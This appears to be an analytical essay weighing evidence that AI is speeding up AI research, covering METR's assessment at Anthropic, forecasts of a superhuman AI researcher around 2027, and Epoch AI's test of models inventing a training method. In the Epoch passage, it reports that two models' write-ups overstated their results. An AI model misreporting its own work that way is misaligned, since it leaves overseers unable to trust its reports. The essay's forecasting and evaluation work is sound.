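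The AI Futures Model differs from Kwa's model mainly in how automation ends. In Kwa's model, people always keep some research tasks, whereas in the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does all coding and then surpasses the best human researcher in research taste. No research subtask that only people can do is left to delay progress, though limited computing power and harder ideas can still slow it.

That result depends on treating research taste as one smooth quantity. If choosing a direction, designing an evaluation and interpreting a surprising result improve at different rates, one of them could lag and become the slow subtask that sets the date. Kwa's simpler model, however, leaves out any extra gain from superhuman taste. Even so, in METR's note Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. There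 is also reason to take the shortage of experiments seriously, because in the note's simulations with fast automation, each human or AI coder has much less computing power in 2030 than today.

### Has the loop started?

The best evidence that AI that does AI research has cancelled the slowdown comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

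The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

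A faster index doesn't by itself show a feedback loop, because a company could get the same result by buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

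Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He also notes that data from public models alone fit a different account, in which one model (Mythos) was a large jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule that account out.

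In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August assessment that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Only one of the two factors in effective compute, software, has sped up, so it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the higher pace, so after several months the gain must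 be larger, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The tenfold figure is sensitive to the assumed weights. Doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour if labour has half the weight, but 26 times as much at the middle of Kwa's ranges, where labour has about a quarter of the weight. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain means AI instantly does the work that used to fill 90% of a researcher's time. The other 10% could consist entirely of subtasks that AI can't do.

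### The case for 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figures give about the same number if one adds 1 to 80% of the measured gain of 0.9. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's plausible range.

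As recently as August, the group's most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, and even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

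They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
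| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late. The forecasts could also be too early, since employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from METR's speed-up or from Anthropic's own data. If the true AI-driven speed-up is 1.24, the forecasts from those methods all move later.

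The February date needs particular caution because filtering keeps the rare simulations in which AI had a large effect early. In the median simulation kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which made the forecasts later. They don't know why their model was so wrong about 2026, and say they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes. The model gave its starting point a chance of under 4%, so it may need a different structure, which filtering can't provide.

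Mowshowitz was much less surprised by the speed-up itself. He thinks people who changed their forecasts a great deal should have expected it from what the companies had already said. That is a fair criticism of the old forecasts, but it doesn't show what will happen next, because a company can double its pace before automating any of the hardest subtasks.

### Can AI find the ideas?

Direct tests of AI on open-ended research give much less support for 2027. In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models in the main comparison had never seen the paper on this method. They could write code and run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.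 Epoch AI then compared the improvement from their best method with that from the human one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

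The test covered one method and a few models, and human researchers also often fail to find a good new method. A fairer comparison would give people the same problem, budget and time without showing them the answer. Companies also have stronger internal models, and their staff can redirect a project that is going wrong. But anyone who forecasts that AI will replace the whole research staff within about a year has to explain why the best result was 15% when the models worked alone.

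In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division of labour. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that AI can do the work that takes up most of a project's hours and still produce nothing that experts accept. The useless evaluation designs that Kinniment and colleagues got from public models are consistent with this.

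Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. The gap they see between verifiable and open-ended work matters here because it would let the loop run at full speed on one part of the list and barely touch the other. (Their broader argument, that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities do, concerns adoption, not feasibility.)

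However, AI research has more checkable goals than most sciences, such as a lower prediction error or a cheaper training run. Owen and Bye write that AI can already make datasets and improve a given metric, among other tasks. A company might therefore raise effective compute a lot through measurable work alone, while people make the few open-ended decisions. It is unclear whether models with more effective compute would then be able to make those decisions too. The AI Futures Model assumes that they would, at a rate its forecasters estimated from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Open-ended judgement could improve more slowly than those measures did if it needs kinds of practice that nobody can yet score.

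### What would show the loop winning

An increase in the total amount of work AI does can't settle the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of useful code, so an eightfold rise means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the code has little value. One reader favoured something like the second explanation, saying that a company can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

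Anthropic's measure of who leads the work is closer to what a hazard model needs. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. So in six months, AI took the lead in about a quarter of the work that people led in February. This is a high average hazard, but it could come entirely from the easier work.

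An average can be very misleading. Suppose AI research consists of 80 easy subtasks and 20 hard ones, and AI automates 40 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones in the first year. The table shows two possibilities for the second year.

| | First year | Second year, faster on easy work | Second year, faster on hard work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subtasks automated | 40 of 80 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
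| Hard subtasks automated | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Average hazard | 41% | 53% | 41% |

The loop is overcoming the slowdown in the last column, where the yearly hazard for hard research subtasks rises. Raising that hazard from 5% to 21% cuts the average time AI still needs to finish them from 70 years to about 16. The average alone is misleading, because it shows acceleration in the middle column and none in the last.

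Tracking a list of hard subtasks drawn up in advance would reveal such a rise. Epoch AI's test could be one item on the list if its researchers kept finding human methods too recent for the models to have been trained on. If models went from 15% to 50% of the human gain on a series of such methods, that would be much stronger evidence than another eightfold rise in code. With only 19 hard subtasks and a 5% annual hazard, four successes in a year would have about a 1% chance, but two could easily be luck.

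The forecaster also has to compare the hazard with the growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows twice as fast and the yearly hazard for hard subtasks also doubles, AI that does AI research is speeding up their automation. If that hazard stays at 5%, the same amount of progress is now less likely to automate a hard subtask, and the faster growth has only kept the slowdown from getting worse.
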